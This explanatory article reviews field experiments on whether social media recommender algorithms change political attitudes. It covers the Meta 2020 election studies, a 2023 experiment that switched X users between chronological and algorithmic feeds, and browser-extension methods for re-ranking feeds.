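# Field experiments on whether recommended political content changes political attitudes

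## What the experiments test and why randomisation is needed

Platforms such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) use recommender systems, software that selects and orders posts or videos for each user. The ranking is usually based on predicted engagement, the chance that the user will watch, like, reply or share. These systems determine much of the political material that people see. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which a quarter of US adults name social media as their main source of news. Since about 2018, researchers have run field experiments to test whether this material changes political attitudes. They recruit ordinary users, randomly assign them to different kinds of feed, and survey them afterwards.

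Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2022) reviewed 496 articles in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*. They found that digital media use often goes together with growing polarization and falling political trust, especially in established democracies. It also goes together with more political participation. The review covers digital media in general, so it doesn't show how much recommender systems contribute.

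### How a recommender builds a feed

A chronological feed lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. An algorithmic feed takes several steps, and *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes the usual design. A fast, rough search gathers a wide set of candidate items. A slower model then scores each one, and a final step adjusts the list as a whole, for example to keep it varied.

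The description that X (2026) released with the code of its "For You" feed is a current example. The system draws candidates from two pools: recent posts by accounts the user follows, and posts from the rest of the platform that resemble what the user has engaged with before. It removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts by blocked authors. For each remaining post, a model estimates the probability of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, blocking the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

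score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks and reports carry negative ones. With invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −50 for a block, a holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. An angry post about a senator, with a 5% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of a block, scores 0.05 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.35 and ranks above the photo. The score has no separate term for politics, so a political post rises when the model predicts that people will respond to it.

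Other platforms count different responses. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* lists expected watch time as YouTube's main target, and a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments as Facebook's. Order matters a lot on all of these platforms because people stop scrolling. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. Exposure means the content that actually appears on a user's screen, so it excludes the other 70%.

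The system records whatever the user does next and uses that record to make later predictions. According to a calculation in the same essay, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos.

### The loop between preference and recommendation

This learning creates a feedback loop. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a process in which people's choices supply the data that train the recommender, and its output influences their later choices. In politics, the loop may also include attitudes, which shape what people click and may in turn be shaped by what the recommender shows them. A researcher who finds that people with conservative feeds hold conservative views therefore learns very little about persuasion, because the views may have produced the feed.

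Democrats and Republicans on X see different political posts mostly because they follow different accounts. Gauthier and colleagues, who grouped Republicans with Independents, measured the average share of political posts in each group's feed that were conservative. In the chronological feed, the share was 5.4% for Democrats and 52.4% for Republicans and Independents, a gap of 47 percentage points. In the algorithmic feed, the shares were 9.3% and 54.2%, a gap of 45 points. The algorithm thus moved both groups' feeds a little in the conservative direction. Even the chronological figures may reflect the algorithm's influence, since people may have found some of the accounts they follow through earlier recommendations.

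Watching people for longer does not remove the problem. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, point out that records of what people watched omit what the platform offered them, and cannot show what they would have watched without recommendations. They instead used bots that first watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One bot then continued with that person's actual choices, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. The bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing than the real person, and the gap was widest for heavy viewers of far-right channels. A very partisan viewing history can therefore result largely from the viewer's own choices, even when the recommender appears to have caused it. Because bots have no political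 opinions, this method can measure effects on what people watch but not on their attitudes.

The best test of whether detailed data about each user can correct for prior differences comes from advertising. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, took 663 randomised advertising experiments on Facebook and tried to recover the true effects without using the control groups, by adjusting statistically for more than 5,000 facts about each user. For early responses such as page views, the median increase was 29% in the experiments but 83% under the better of two adjustment methods. For purchases and similar outcomes, the figures were 5% and 24%. Adverts differ from political posts, but the same problem arises with both because a platform picks the audience for an item partly by who is likely to respond, using details that it does not keep. Academics studying political content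 usually have far less data than this team had.

Random assignment breaks the connection between people's prior attitudes and the type of feed they get. If a coin toss decides who gets which feed, the two groups have on average the same mix of prior attitudes and other characteristics, including those nobody thought to measure. People in both groups keep clicking and their feeds keep adapting. Any systematic difference in later attitudes is therefore an effect of the assignment, including the adaptations that followed it.

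### From assignment to attitude

An experiment of this kind depends on a causal chain:

assignment → what is shown → what is consumed → what attitude results

Participants may ignore the feed they are assigned. Gauthier and colleagues paid people to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among participants whose feed the researchers could check through a browser extension, 89% were on the assigned one; in the full sample, 85% said they had kept to it always or most of the time. Participants who comply may still see much the same politics as before. Changing feeds moved the conservative share of the political posts Rita saw by less than two percentage points. The share of posts from news outlets differed far more, at 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the algorithmic one. Researchers therefore need a record of the feeds to know what the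 treatment was.

People also skip some of what they are shown. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built an imitation of YouTube and randomised the suggestions that appeared after each video. Some participants got two videos from each side of an issue, while others got three that matched the video they had just watched and one that opposed it. If people had picked at random, the slanted suggestions would have shifted their viewing by about 12 percentage points. Viewing shifted by that much among conservatives but by only 6 points among liberals, whose own choices offset about half of the change in what was suggested.

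In the same experiments, the slanted menus clearly changed what people watched but hardly changed their attitudes on gun control and the minimum wage. The sessions averaged 23 minutes, so they provide limited evidence about the effects of months of use.

A last problem arises after the chain has run its course, when participants leave before anyone measures their attitudes. In the X experiment, 22.7% of those who had to change feeds dropped out, against 20.9% of those who did not. If the people who leave are those whom the new feed annoyed, the remaining groups are no longer alike. (The X team tested for this and concluded that it did not explain their results.)

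If an experiment records only which feed participants were assigned and what their attitudes were afterwards, a finding of no attitude change is hard to interpret. The content may have failed to persuade, or hardly anyone may have seen it. Newer experiments also measure what happens in between. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a trial of alternative ranking algorithms with 9,386 social media users, separately estimated effects on what participants saw, what they did on the platform and what they thought.

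### Reading an effect

The basic result of such an experiment is the intention-to-treat effect, or ITT:

ITT = mean outcome of those assigned to treatment − mean outcome of those assigned to control

Researchers analyse participants in their assigned groups, whatever the participants did afterwards. Suppose 100 people are assigned to an algorithmic feed and 100 to a chronological one, and all later rate their support for a border policy from 0 to 100. The first group averages 53 and the second 50, so the ITT is 3 points. Suppose also that 20 people in the first group disliked the algorithmic feed and went back to the old one. They average 41, and the 80 who stayed average 56. An analyst who drops the 20 gets an effect of 6 points, twice the ITT, because dropping them reintroduces self-selection: it removes people who dislike the algorithmic feed from one group but leaves similar people in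 the other. A sounder way to allow for non-compliance is to estimate the complier effect, the average effect on people whose exposure the assignment changed.

To compare outcomes measured on different scales, researchers divide each effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people differ on that outcome. With an SD of 25 points, the invented 3-point effect is 3 ÷ 25 = 0.12 SD. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95% of repeated studies. For the 200 people above, the interval would run from about −4 to 10 points, which is compatible with no effect. With 5,000 people, it would run from about 1.6 to 4.4 points.

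Real effects in this field are often that size. In the X experiment, switching people who had previously used the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed moved an overall index of their policy attitudes and views of current news 0.12 SD in the conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21).

### Which attitudes can move

"Political attitude" covers several things, and experiments that seem to disagree have sometimes measured different ones. Issue positions are opinions on policy, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. Policy priorities are how important a person thinks each issue is, and someone can come to rank crime above health care without changing position on either. Views of current events are opinions about particular people and episodes, such as a war or a criminal investigation. Affective polarization is how much more warmly a person feels towards their own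 party than towards the opposing one. Researchers usually measure it with feeling thermometers, which are survey questions that ask for a rating from 0 to 100 degrees. Party identification is whether a person considers themselves a Democrat, a Republican or neither.

On X, switching to the algorithmic feed shifted policy priorities by 0.11 SD, views of the investigations into Donald Trump by 0.08 SD and views of the war in Ukraine by 0.12 SD. The effect on an index combining partisanship and affective polarization was within 0.01 SD of zero. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that partisanship and feelings towards the parties are harder to change over short periods. This is plausible, because many people have held a party identity for decades and seven weeks of posts add little to the experience behind it. When an event is new, the same posts may be a large part of what a person has heard about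 it.

This ranking does not always hold. The same paper cites another experiment on X in which researchers moved posts expressing partisan animosity up or down the feed, and affective polarization changed. The subject of the posts probably matters as much as how deeply people hold the attitude. The studies on the YouTube imitation only weakly support the idea that attitudes on less partisan issues change more easily. Liu and colleagues detected only two small shifts in response to slanted recommendations, both on the minimum wage, which divides the parties less than gun control does. A second study of the minimum wage with a different sample found none.

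### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Public debates about algorithms and politics tend to conflate three questions: what the algorithm promotes, whether seeing that content persuades anyone, and whether the algorithm, as a platform deploys it, changes a society.

An audit can show what a recommender promotes, but it does not measure attitudes. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 automated accounts that first watched videos favouring one party or none. Accounts trained on Republican videos then received about 11.5% more content favouring their own party than accounts trained on Democratic videos received favouring theirs. This is good evidence that TikTok's recommendations were skewed, but it does not show whether the skew changed any voter's mind.

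Measuring persuasion requires human participants and random assignment, and the result depends on what the researchers randomise. In the experiment on an imitation of YouTube, the first video shown to moderates affected their policy views, but slanting the later recommendations, from which they could choose freely, mostly did not. Content can therefore persuade people even when a change to the algorithm that recommends it has little effect.

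The question about society is the hardest to answer because a trial changes the feeds of only a few thousand people. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) tried to address it by fitting a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022, then simulating a chronological feed for all users. In the simulation, attention spread over more accounts, and the audiences of different accounts overlapped more. An experiment that compares individuals could miss such a change in the structure of the debate. However, the model simulates retweets and does not include attitudes, so the result gives no estimate of political effects.

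Deployment across a whole platform also changes what people write. Participants may influence people outside their group, which researchers call interference, and politicians adjust to whatever gets attention. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes that US politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts attracted more attention. Someone who spends seven weeks on a chronological feed still reads posts by politicians who learned to write this way.

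## Switching a platform's ranking off and on

The most direct way to test a ranking algorithm is to turn it off for some users and compare them with the rest. Researchers working with Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, did this during the 2020 US presidential election and detected no change in political attitudes. The 2023 experiment on X included the same test and also found no effect. But the researchers also moved other users from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one, and those users' attitudes did change. How much the Meta results reveal about algorithms depends on why turning the algorithm on had an effect when turning it off did not.

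### The Meta experiments of 2020

The project began when researchers at Meta proposed a partnership to Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who brought in 15 more academics. Under the terms described in the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023), Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it could not censor findings. The academics took no payment. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), Michael Wagner, who evaluated the collaboration as its rapporteur, praised the studies as rigorous but thought that Meta's influence over the agenda had reduced the researchers' independence.

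Meta recruited participants by placing invitations at the top of people's feeds in August and September 2020. On Facebook, 193,880 users agreed, or 1.3% of those who saw the invitation. The researchers invited them to complete five surveys before and after the election. Participants also shared their activity on the platform, which gave the researchers a full record of what appeared in each person's feed. Independent researchers can usually get such a record only for a small subsample. Because the volunteers used Facebook more than most people do, the researchers weighted the attitude results to represent Facebook users overall.

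Each experiment lasted about three months. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) removed every reshared post from the treatment group's feeds. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) lowered the ranking of posts from sources that shared the participant's political leaning.

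*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a fourth experiment, using data from the same 2020 project. It appeared in *Science Advances* on 29 July 2026 and is the Meta-backed study of untrustworthy content that was in the news that month.

The table gives the number of participants in each experiment, with treatment and control groups combined, and the main changes in exposure. The rounded sample sizes in the first two rows come from Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

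| Change to the feed | Participants | Main changes in what the treatment group saw |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | Facebook: political content up 15.2%, untrustworthy sources up 68.8%, uncivil posts down 43%. Instagram: political content up 4.8%, untrustworthy sources up 22.1% |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Political content down nearly 20%, political news down by more than half, untrustworthy sources down 30.6% |
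| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Like-minded sources down from 53.7% to 36.2% of posts seen |
| Posts from untrustworthy sources removed | Nearly 16,000 on Facebook and Instagram | Untrustworthy sources down about 70% |

The chronological feed raised the political share of what people saw, but it also reduced the time they spent on the platform. Participants who kept the algorithm spent 73% more time per day on Facebook than the average US user, while those on the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the change cut their time by about a fifth. If both groups saw posts at the same rate per minute, those on the chronological feed saw about 9% fewer political posts in total. Some of the lost time went to other platforms that recommend content. Iyer reports that participants spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube over the study period.

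Removing reshared posts also had mixed effects on exposure. It removed a lot of misinformation from feeds, but even more news from trustworthy outlets.

In the experiment on like-minded sources, the researchers used a Facebook classifier that scored each user's politics from 0 (left) to 1 (right). They scored Pages and groups by the average of their audiences. They then demoted everything from friends, Pages and groups that scored 0.6 or above for participants on the right, and 0.4 or below for participants on the left. The demotion covered family news as well as politics, and it was the strongest they could apply without leaving some people's feeds nearly empty.

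The average participant in the control group saw 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. The average participant in the treatment group saw 255, with 92 from like-minded sources. The share of the feed from sources that leaned neither way rose from 25.6% to 35.9%, while the share from the opposing side rose less, from 20.7% to 27.9%. Participants in the treatment group engaged less with like-minded posts overall, but commented on and reshared the ones they still saw at a higher rate than the control group did.

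### Null results and what they exclude

Guess and colleagues predicted that a chronological feed would reduce both disagreement over policy and affective polarization. Neither changed significantly on Facebook or Instagram, nor did political knowledge or self-reported turnout. Removing reshares also had no detectable effect on polarization, trust in the media, belief in the legitimacy of the election or support for political violence.

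The reshares experiment had one effect beyond the platform, reducing participants' knowledge of recent news. The decrease was clear among participants, but the researchers were less certain that it would apply to all Facebook users. Guess's explanation, in the Princeton SPIA article, is that reshares leave people better informed on balance because more reshares come from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. This finding makes the null results on political attitudes more credible, because it shows that the surveys were sensitive enough to detect an effect of the feed on the same people's knowledge.

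Nyhan and colleagues calculated equivalence bounds, the largest effects still compatible with the data, for their eight main outcomes, which included affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, with bounds of about ±0.1 SD. The remaining estimate, for whether people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056 SD, with bounds of 0.001 and 0.111. In this estimate, people who saw fewer like-minded posts were slightly more consistent in their partisanship, which is the opposite of what a theory of echo chambers would predict.

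For all eight outcomes, the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction. They also looked for effects in subgroups, such as people with extreme views or those who had seen the most like-minded content. None of the 272 estimates was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

These bounds are tight, but most of the outcomes measure how strongly people lean towards their own side. If an algorithm moved everyone slightly to the right, conservatives would lean more strongly towards their side and liberals less strongly towards theirs, and the two changes would largely cancel out in the overall average. Such a shift should appear in the separate estimates for liberals and conservatives, where Nyhan and colleagues found nothing significant. But those estimates are less precise than the overall ones, so the experiment rules out a change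 in polarization more firmly than a small shift of everyone in one direction.

### Small doses and long histories

The feeds changed a lot in percentage terms, but the amount of political content affected was modest. The treatment group in the like-minded experiment saw 51 fewer like-minded posts a day. According to the University of Texas at Austin, politics made up 13.5% of participants' Facebook feeds. At that rate, about seven of the 51 posts would have been political. Nyhan and colleagues add that Facebook supplies only a small part of most people's information, and that people are hard to persuade during a presidential election because they already have strong views of the candidates.

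The experiment on untrustworthy sources changed feeds even less. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, estimates that it affected about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day, and about 12 of 1,050 on Instagram. Content from these sources made up 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw and 0.1% on Instagram, and 23% of Facebook users received nearly 80% of it. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found no measurable effects on their outcomes, which included belief in false claims and polarization, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such content. Rizoiu notes that the estimates for this group are less precise. That imprecision matters because these are the people whose feeds would have changed substantially when the content was removed.

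Rizoiu also objects to how the study identifies untrustworthy sources. A source counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it posting misinformation at least twice, and those partners published roughly 300 US fact-checks in January 2020. Misleading posts from sources they had not caught stayed in the feed and counted as trustworthy. The experiment therefore tests the removal of known repeat offenders and provides little evidence about misinformation in general. Meta was also applying emergency measures against misinformation to all users around the election, so even the control group's feeds may have contained unusually little of it. This intervention is no longer possible in the United States, because Meta ended its third-party fact-checking there in April 2025.

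Magdalena Wojcieszak, who worked on the project, concludes in the University of Warsaw's *content exposure on social media* that changes to algorithms have a huge impact on what people see and do but do not influence their political opinions. Wojcieszak suggests that people who encounter misinformation already hold firm views and may seek out material that confirms them. This would explain the null results, but the experiments did not test it. The conclusion about algorithms is also broader than the evidence supports, since the trials lasted about three months and covered two platforms.

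Another limitation of all four experiments is that they took something away from people who had already been using Facebook or Instagram, often for years. If the algorithm had influenced their views in 2015, removing it for a few months in 2020 might not undo the change. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot measure the effects of earlier use. They found no difference between longtime and newer users, but they still recommend experiments on people who are new to a platform. They chose to reduce like-minded content because increasing it might have harmed participants, and they warn that an increase could polarize people more than a reduction depolarizes them. Testing this requires an experiment that adds the algorithm as well as one that removes it.

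### Moving X users in both directions

In 2023, X let each user choose between a chronological tab, "Following", and an algorithmic one, "For you", so Gauthier and colleagues could run such an experiment without the company's help. The survey firm YouGov contacted 13,265 members of its US panel and screened out those who did not use X at least several times a month. Of the rest, 6,043 completed the first survey in July 2023, and 4,965 completed the second about seven weeks later. These 4,965 people form the main sample, which was about 46% Democrats, 32% Independents and 21% Republicans.

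At the start, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. YouGov's software then assigned everyone to one of the two feeds with equal probability, so about half of each group had to switch. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on the assigned feed and returning for the second survey. Comparing those assigned to switch with those assigned to stay measures the effect of turning the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and of turning it off for the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed.

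The researchers estimated both effects with a single regression:

Yᵢ = α + β₁(InitialChronoᵢ × TreatmentAlgoᵢ) + β₂(InitialAlgoᵢ × TreatmentChronoᵢ) + β₃InitialAlgoᵢ + Xᵢ′Γ + εᵢ

Here Yᵢ is person *i*'s answer in the second survey. "Initial" refers to the feed the person used before the experiment, and "Treatment" refers to the assigned feed. Each of these variables is 1 if its description fits and 0 otherwise. Xᵢ stands for background characteristics (such as age, education and party), Γ for their coefficients, and εᵢ for everything else that affects the answer. For someone who started on the chronological feed and stayed there, the first three variables are all 0, so α is the baseline. Switching the algorithm on adds β₁. Someone who started on the algorithmic feed begins at α + β₃, and switching the algorithm off adds β₂.

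The averages for three of the survey measures, unadjusted for participants' background, show how this works. The first is an average score for sharing Republican policy priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The second is the percentage of participants who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and the third is the percentage who lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

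| Starting feed → assigned feed | In the equation | Republican priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | No positive view of Zelensky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological → chronological | α | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological → algorithmic | α + β₁ | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic → algorithmic | α + β₃ | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic → chronological | α + β₃ + β₂ | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

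Random assignment justifies comparing the first row with the second, and the third with the fourth. In the Zelensky column, switching the algorithm on raised the figure by about 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 13.0), and switching it off lowered it by less than one point. Random assignment does not justify comparing the first and third rows, which gives β₃, because those people had chosen their own feeds. Still, the pattern is suggestive, because after seven weeks on the algorithm, people who had previously avoided it gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along.

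### The size of the asymmetry

Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current news into one index, because testing many questions separately will turn up some effects by chance. Switching the algorithm on produced the conservative shift of 0.12 SD described earlier. Switching it off moved the index by 0.02 SD in the same direction, and the reported p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If removing the algorithm had fully reversed the effect of adding it, the estimate would have been around −0.12, well outside that range.

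The asymmetry between switching the ranking on and switching it off is unlikely to be due to chance. One result being significant and the other not isn't enough to show that the effects differ, but we can test this by adding the two estimates. If the effects were equal and opposite, the sum would be about zero. It is 0.14 SD, with a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.24, calculated from the two standard errors on the basis that the estimates come from different people.

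On X in 2023, neither switching to the algorithm nor leaving it (0.002 SD) changed partisanship or affective polarization. The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram also found no change in these outcomes.

The algorithm also made people use X more. Switching it on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 SD (0.03 to 0.25), while switching it off lowered engagement by 0.06 SD, which was not significant at the 5% level. People who switched to the algorithm might therefore have become more conservative simply because they spent more time on X. The results held when the researchers adjusted for use of X after the experiment, which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out, because the algorithm itself affected how much people used X.

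The main weakness of the switching-on result is its small sample, about 600 people in each condition. Gauthier and colleagues asked about policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine only in the second survey, so they could not adjust for each person's earlier views. The confidence intervals allow for chance differences between the groups at the start, but baseline measures would probably have made the intervals narrower. The effects appear to come from Republicans and Independents, with Democrats barely changing, but the researchers say their sample is too small to test such differences reliably.

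### What X's algorithm promoted

The researchers offered participants extra money to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from both their algorithmic and chronological feeds. At the start, 784 people ran it, and 599 did at the end. The researchers could then compare what the algorithm selected for each person with what that person would have seen in chronological order. A language model, Llama 3, labelled each post's political leaning and type, and the researchers checked some of the labels against human judgements.

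The algorithm favoured popular posts. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. The algorithm raised entertainment accounts' share of the feed by 9.1 percentage points. Political activists' share rose by 5.9 points, a relative increase of 27%, while news organizations lost more than half of their share. Conservative posts gained 2.9 points (20%) and liberal posts gained 1.0 point (3%).

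The algorithm raised the conservative share of political content for everyone, but it gave both Democrats and Republicans more posts from activists on their own side. This campaigning replaced some professional news.

The experiment does not show why conservative posts did better. They may have attracted more likes and replies, or X may have treated them differently. The trial took place in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, but Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016.

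These measurements also show that switching off the algorithm changed feeds differently on each platform. Moving from the algorithmic to the chronological feed increased the share of political content on Facebook but reduced it on X, from 50.2% to 46.5%. X was also far more political to begin with, since politics made up only 13.5% of the Facebook participants' feeds. A null result on Facebook is therefore weak evidence about X, even if adding and removing an algorithm have symmetric effects.

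### The explanation from new follows

Gauthier and colleagues argue that the algorithm has a lasting effect because it changes which accounts people follow. Users start to follow some of the unfamiliar accounts that the "For you" feed recommends, and they still see those accounts in the chronological feed after the algorithm is switched off.

Using account names that 2,387 participants had shared, the researchers looked up whom they followed after the experiment. People who had switched to the algorithmic feed followed more conservative accounts than those who had stayed on the chronological feed, by 0.17 SD (0.03 to 0.31), and more conservative political activists, by 0.18 SD (0.05 to 0.32). The two groups did not differ significantly in how many liberal accounts or news outlets they followed. People who had switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of account they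 followed, so there is no sign that people unfollow conservative accounts once the recommendations stop.

The browser extension provided a more direct test. It recorded both feeds, so the researchers could see the chronological feed that people using the algorithm would have gone back to. Among people who had switched the algorithm on, posts by conservative accounts made up 9.0 percentage points more of the chronological feed than among people who had never switched (2.6 to 15.5), a relative increase of 60%. Posts by conservative activists made up 6.1 points more (1.0 to 11.3). The groups had shown no such difference before the experiment, which is consistent with the algorithm having caused it.

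Together these findings are good evidence that seven weeks of recommendations changed people's chronological feeds. But the estimates come from small subsamples, and their intervals range from a slight change to a very large one.

The evidence that the new follows caused the change in *attitudes* is weaker, because the researchers randomised the feed but not the follows, and measured both follows and attitudes at the end. Someone may have followed a conservative activist and then been persuaded by the activist's posts. It is equally possible that posts in the algorithmic feed persuaded the person first, and that they then followed the activist as a result. In that case, attitudes might last after the algorithm is gone simply because people do not quickly change their minds back.

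No one in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The people who switched it off were long-standing users, and the researchers assume that they had gone through the same process earlier. If so, one might expect them to follow many more conservative accounts than people who had kept to the chronological feed, but the difference was small. On the researchers' unadjusted measure, which runs from 0 to 1, long-standing users of the algorithm scored 0.098, people who stayed on the chronological feed scored 0.080, and those who had used the algorithm for only seven weeks scored 0.117. This comparison gives only slight support to the theory of accumulated follows, and it is not a fair test, because the groups had chosen different feeds and may have had different interests from the start.

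### The explanation from who chose which feed

The two experiments may instead have had different results because they involved different people. The algorithmic feed was the default, so everyone on the chronological feed had chosen to switch. People who do that may react more strongly to what they see. If so, switching the algorithm on could change their attitudes, while switching it on or off at any time might have no effect on the other 76%.

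The two groups differed in measurable ways. Chronological users were more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%) and to be white (82% against 77%). They were also about a year and a half older on average, used X more often, and were more likely to use it for serious news (73% against 68%).

Gauthier and colleagues checked whether these differences could account for the asymmetry by reweighting the chronological group to match the algorithmic group's background characteristics, and then doing the reverse. To match on education alone, each college graduate in the chronological group would count as 56 ÷ 63 = 0.89 of a person, and each non-graduate as 44 ÷ 37 = 1.19. The actual procedure matched on several characteristics together. After reweighting, switching the algorithm on still had an effect and switching it off still did not.

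For the second check, the researchers used the first survey to predict how likely each person was to have chosen the chronological feed. If the traits behind this prediction made people more responsive, then people who resembled chronological users should have reacted more strongly, whichever feed they had been using. The researchers found no significant difference between these people and the others, and the size of the effect depended on the feed a person had actually used.

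Both checks cover only traits that the researchers measured. The measured differences between the groups were fairly small, so background information probably predicts the choice of feed poorly, and the second check would have had little chance of detecting anything. The most plausible reason for leaving a default feed is an attitude towards the feed itself, such as distrust of algorithms or a wish to control what one reads. Gauthier and colleagues accept that unmeasured traits, such as autonomy and the desire for control, may contribute to the asymmetry. Reweighting by age and education would remove little of the influence of such traits.

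The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, which have very different implications for most users. If the effect persists because people keep the accounts they followed or the opinions they formed, most people on X may have moved to the right when they first used the algorithm, and a similar shift could have happened on Facebook and Instagram years before the experiments that found no effect there. If chronological users are unusually responsive, the 0.12 SD shift applies to a quarter of the sample, and the algorithm may never have had much effect on everyone else.

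A longer version of the same design could separate these possibilities. Researchers could switch chronological users to the algorithm for seven weeks, return a random half of them to the chronological feed, and survey everyone again later. If the effect lasted in those who went back, this would support persistence, but only for people who had originally chosen a chronological feed. To learn about everyone else, a platform would have to randomise new users' feeds when they open an account, before the algorithm can influence whom they follow.

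## Re-ranking people's feeds with a browser extension

Gauthier and colleagues could compare only the two feeds that X already offered, and the Meta experiments depended on the company to change people's feeds. A browser extension frees researchers from both constraints. It is a small program that participants add to their web browser, and it can change a page before it appears, as an ad blocker does. Researchers can use one to reorder the posts a platform sends by their own rule, a technique called re-ranking.

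Two large experiments used browser extensions to re-rank people's feeds around the 2024 US election. One moved hostile political posts up or down on X, and the other tried five new ranking rules on Facebook, X and Reddit. Both changed partisan hostility slightly, but neither measured how the platforms' own algorithms affect it.

### How an extension changes a feed

Social media sites load a feed in batches, and an extension can step in each time a new batch arrives. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, set out the procedure:

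1. The extension catches the batch before the browser displays it and sends the text of the posts to the researchers' server.
2. The server scores the posts. It may simply search for keywords, or it may use a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) or a large language model.
3. The server moves, removes or adds posts, depending on their scores and the participant's group.
4. The extension hands the altered batch to the page, which displays it in the platform's usual design. The extension can also insert a survey question that resembles a post.

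The scoring has to be fast because the participant is waiting for the page to load. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) split the scoring into two stages for their experiment on X, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. A small classifier first picked out the political posts in each batch of 35, which took about half a second. In a check against human labels, 92% of the posts it marked as political were political, and it found about 90% of the political posts. The language model GPT-3.5 then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each political post. If an answer took more than eight seconds, the server recorded a "no". The control group's posts came back in their original order but went through the same steps, so both groups waited equally long.

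Moving a post down is fairly easy. The server holds it back and reinserts it when the participant has scrolled far enough. In the X experiment, the distance depended on the post's position and its score from 0 to 8:

places moved down = position × score × 10

A post in third place with a score of 5 would move down 150 places. Participants could still reach it, but only by scrolling a long way in one session.

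Moving posts up is harder because the extension receives only the posts that the platform has already selected. The inventory, the full set of posts the algorithm could have shown, stays on the company's servers. If the algorithm selects for engagement, even the lowest post in a batch may be highly engaging. To show people more of a rare kind of post, researchers therefore have to add posts from elsewhere. They can write new ones, collect them from a list of accounts, or borrow them from other participants' feeds. Borrowed posts are authentic and their buttons work, but they may make less sense in a stranger's feed.

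### Phones, delays and open platforms

The technique works only on websites. In Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, Martin Saveski, who co-led the X experiment, says a version for apps is technically more difficult. The X team told participants to use the site only through a browser during the study. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* accepted anyone who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, and did not change the feeds on their phones. Someone who just met that threshold could have seen unaltered feeds 70% of the time, which would weaken any effect. Neither experiment covers people who use social media only on their phones.

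Re-ranking also slows the site down. The delay was about three seconds when participants first opened X, and one to two seconds on most platforms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The challenge's team increased the delay gradually over each person's first two weeks so that a sudden slowdown wouldn't lead people to remove the extension. Equal delays in all groups should not create differences between them, but they make the setting a little less natural.

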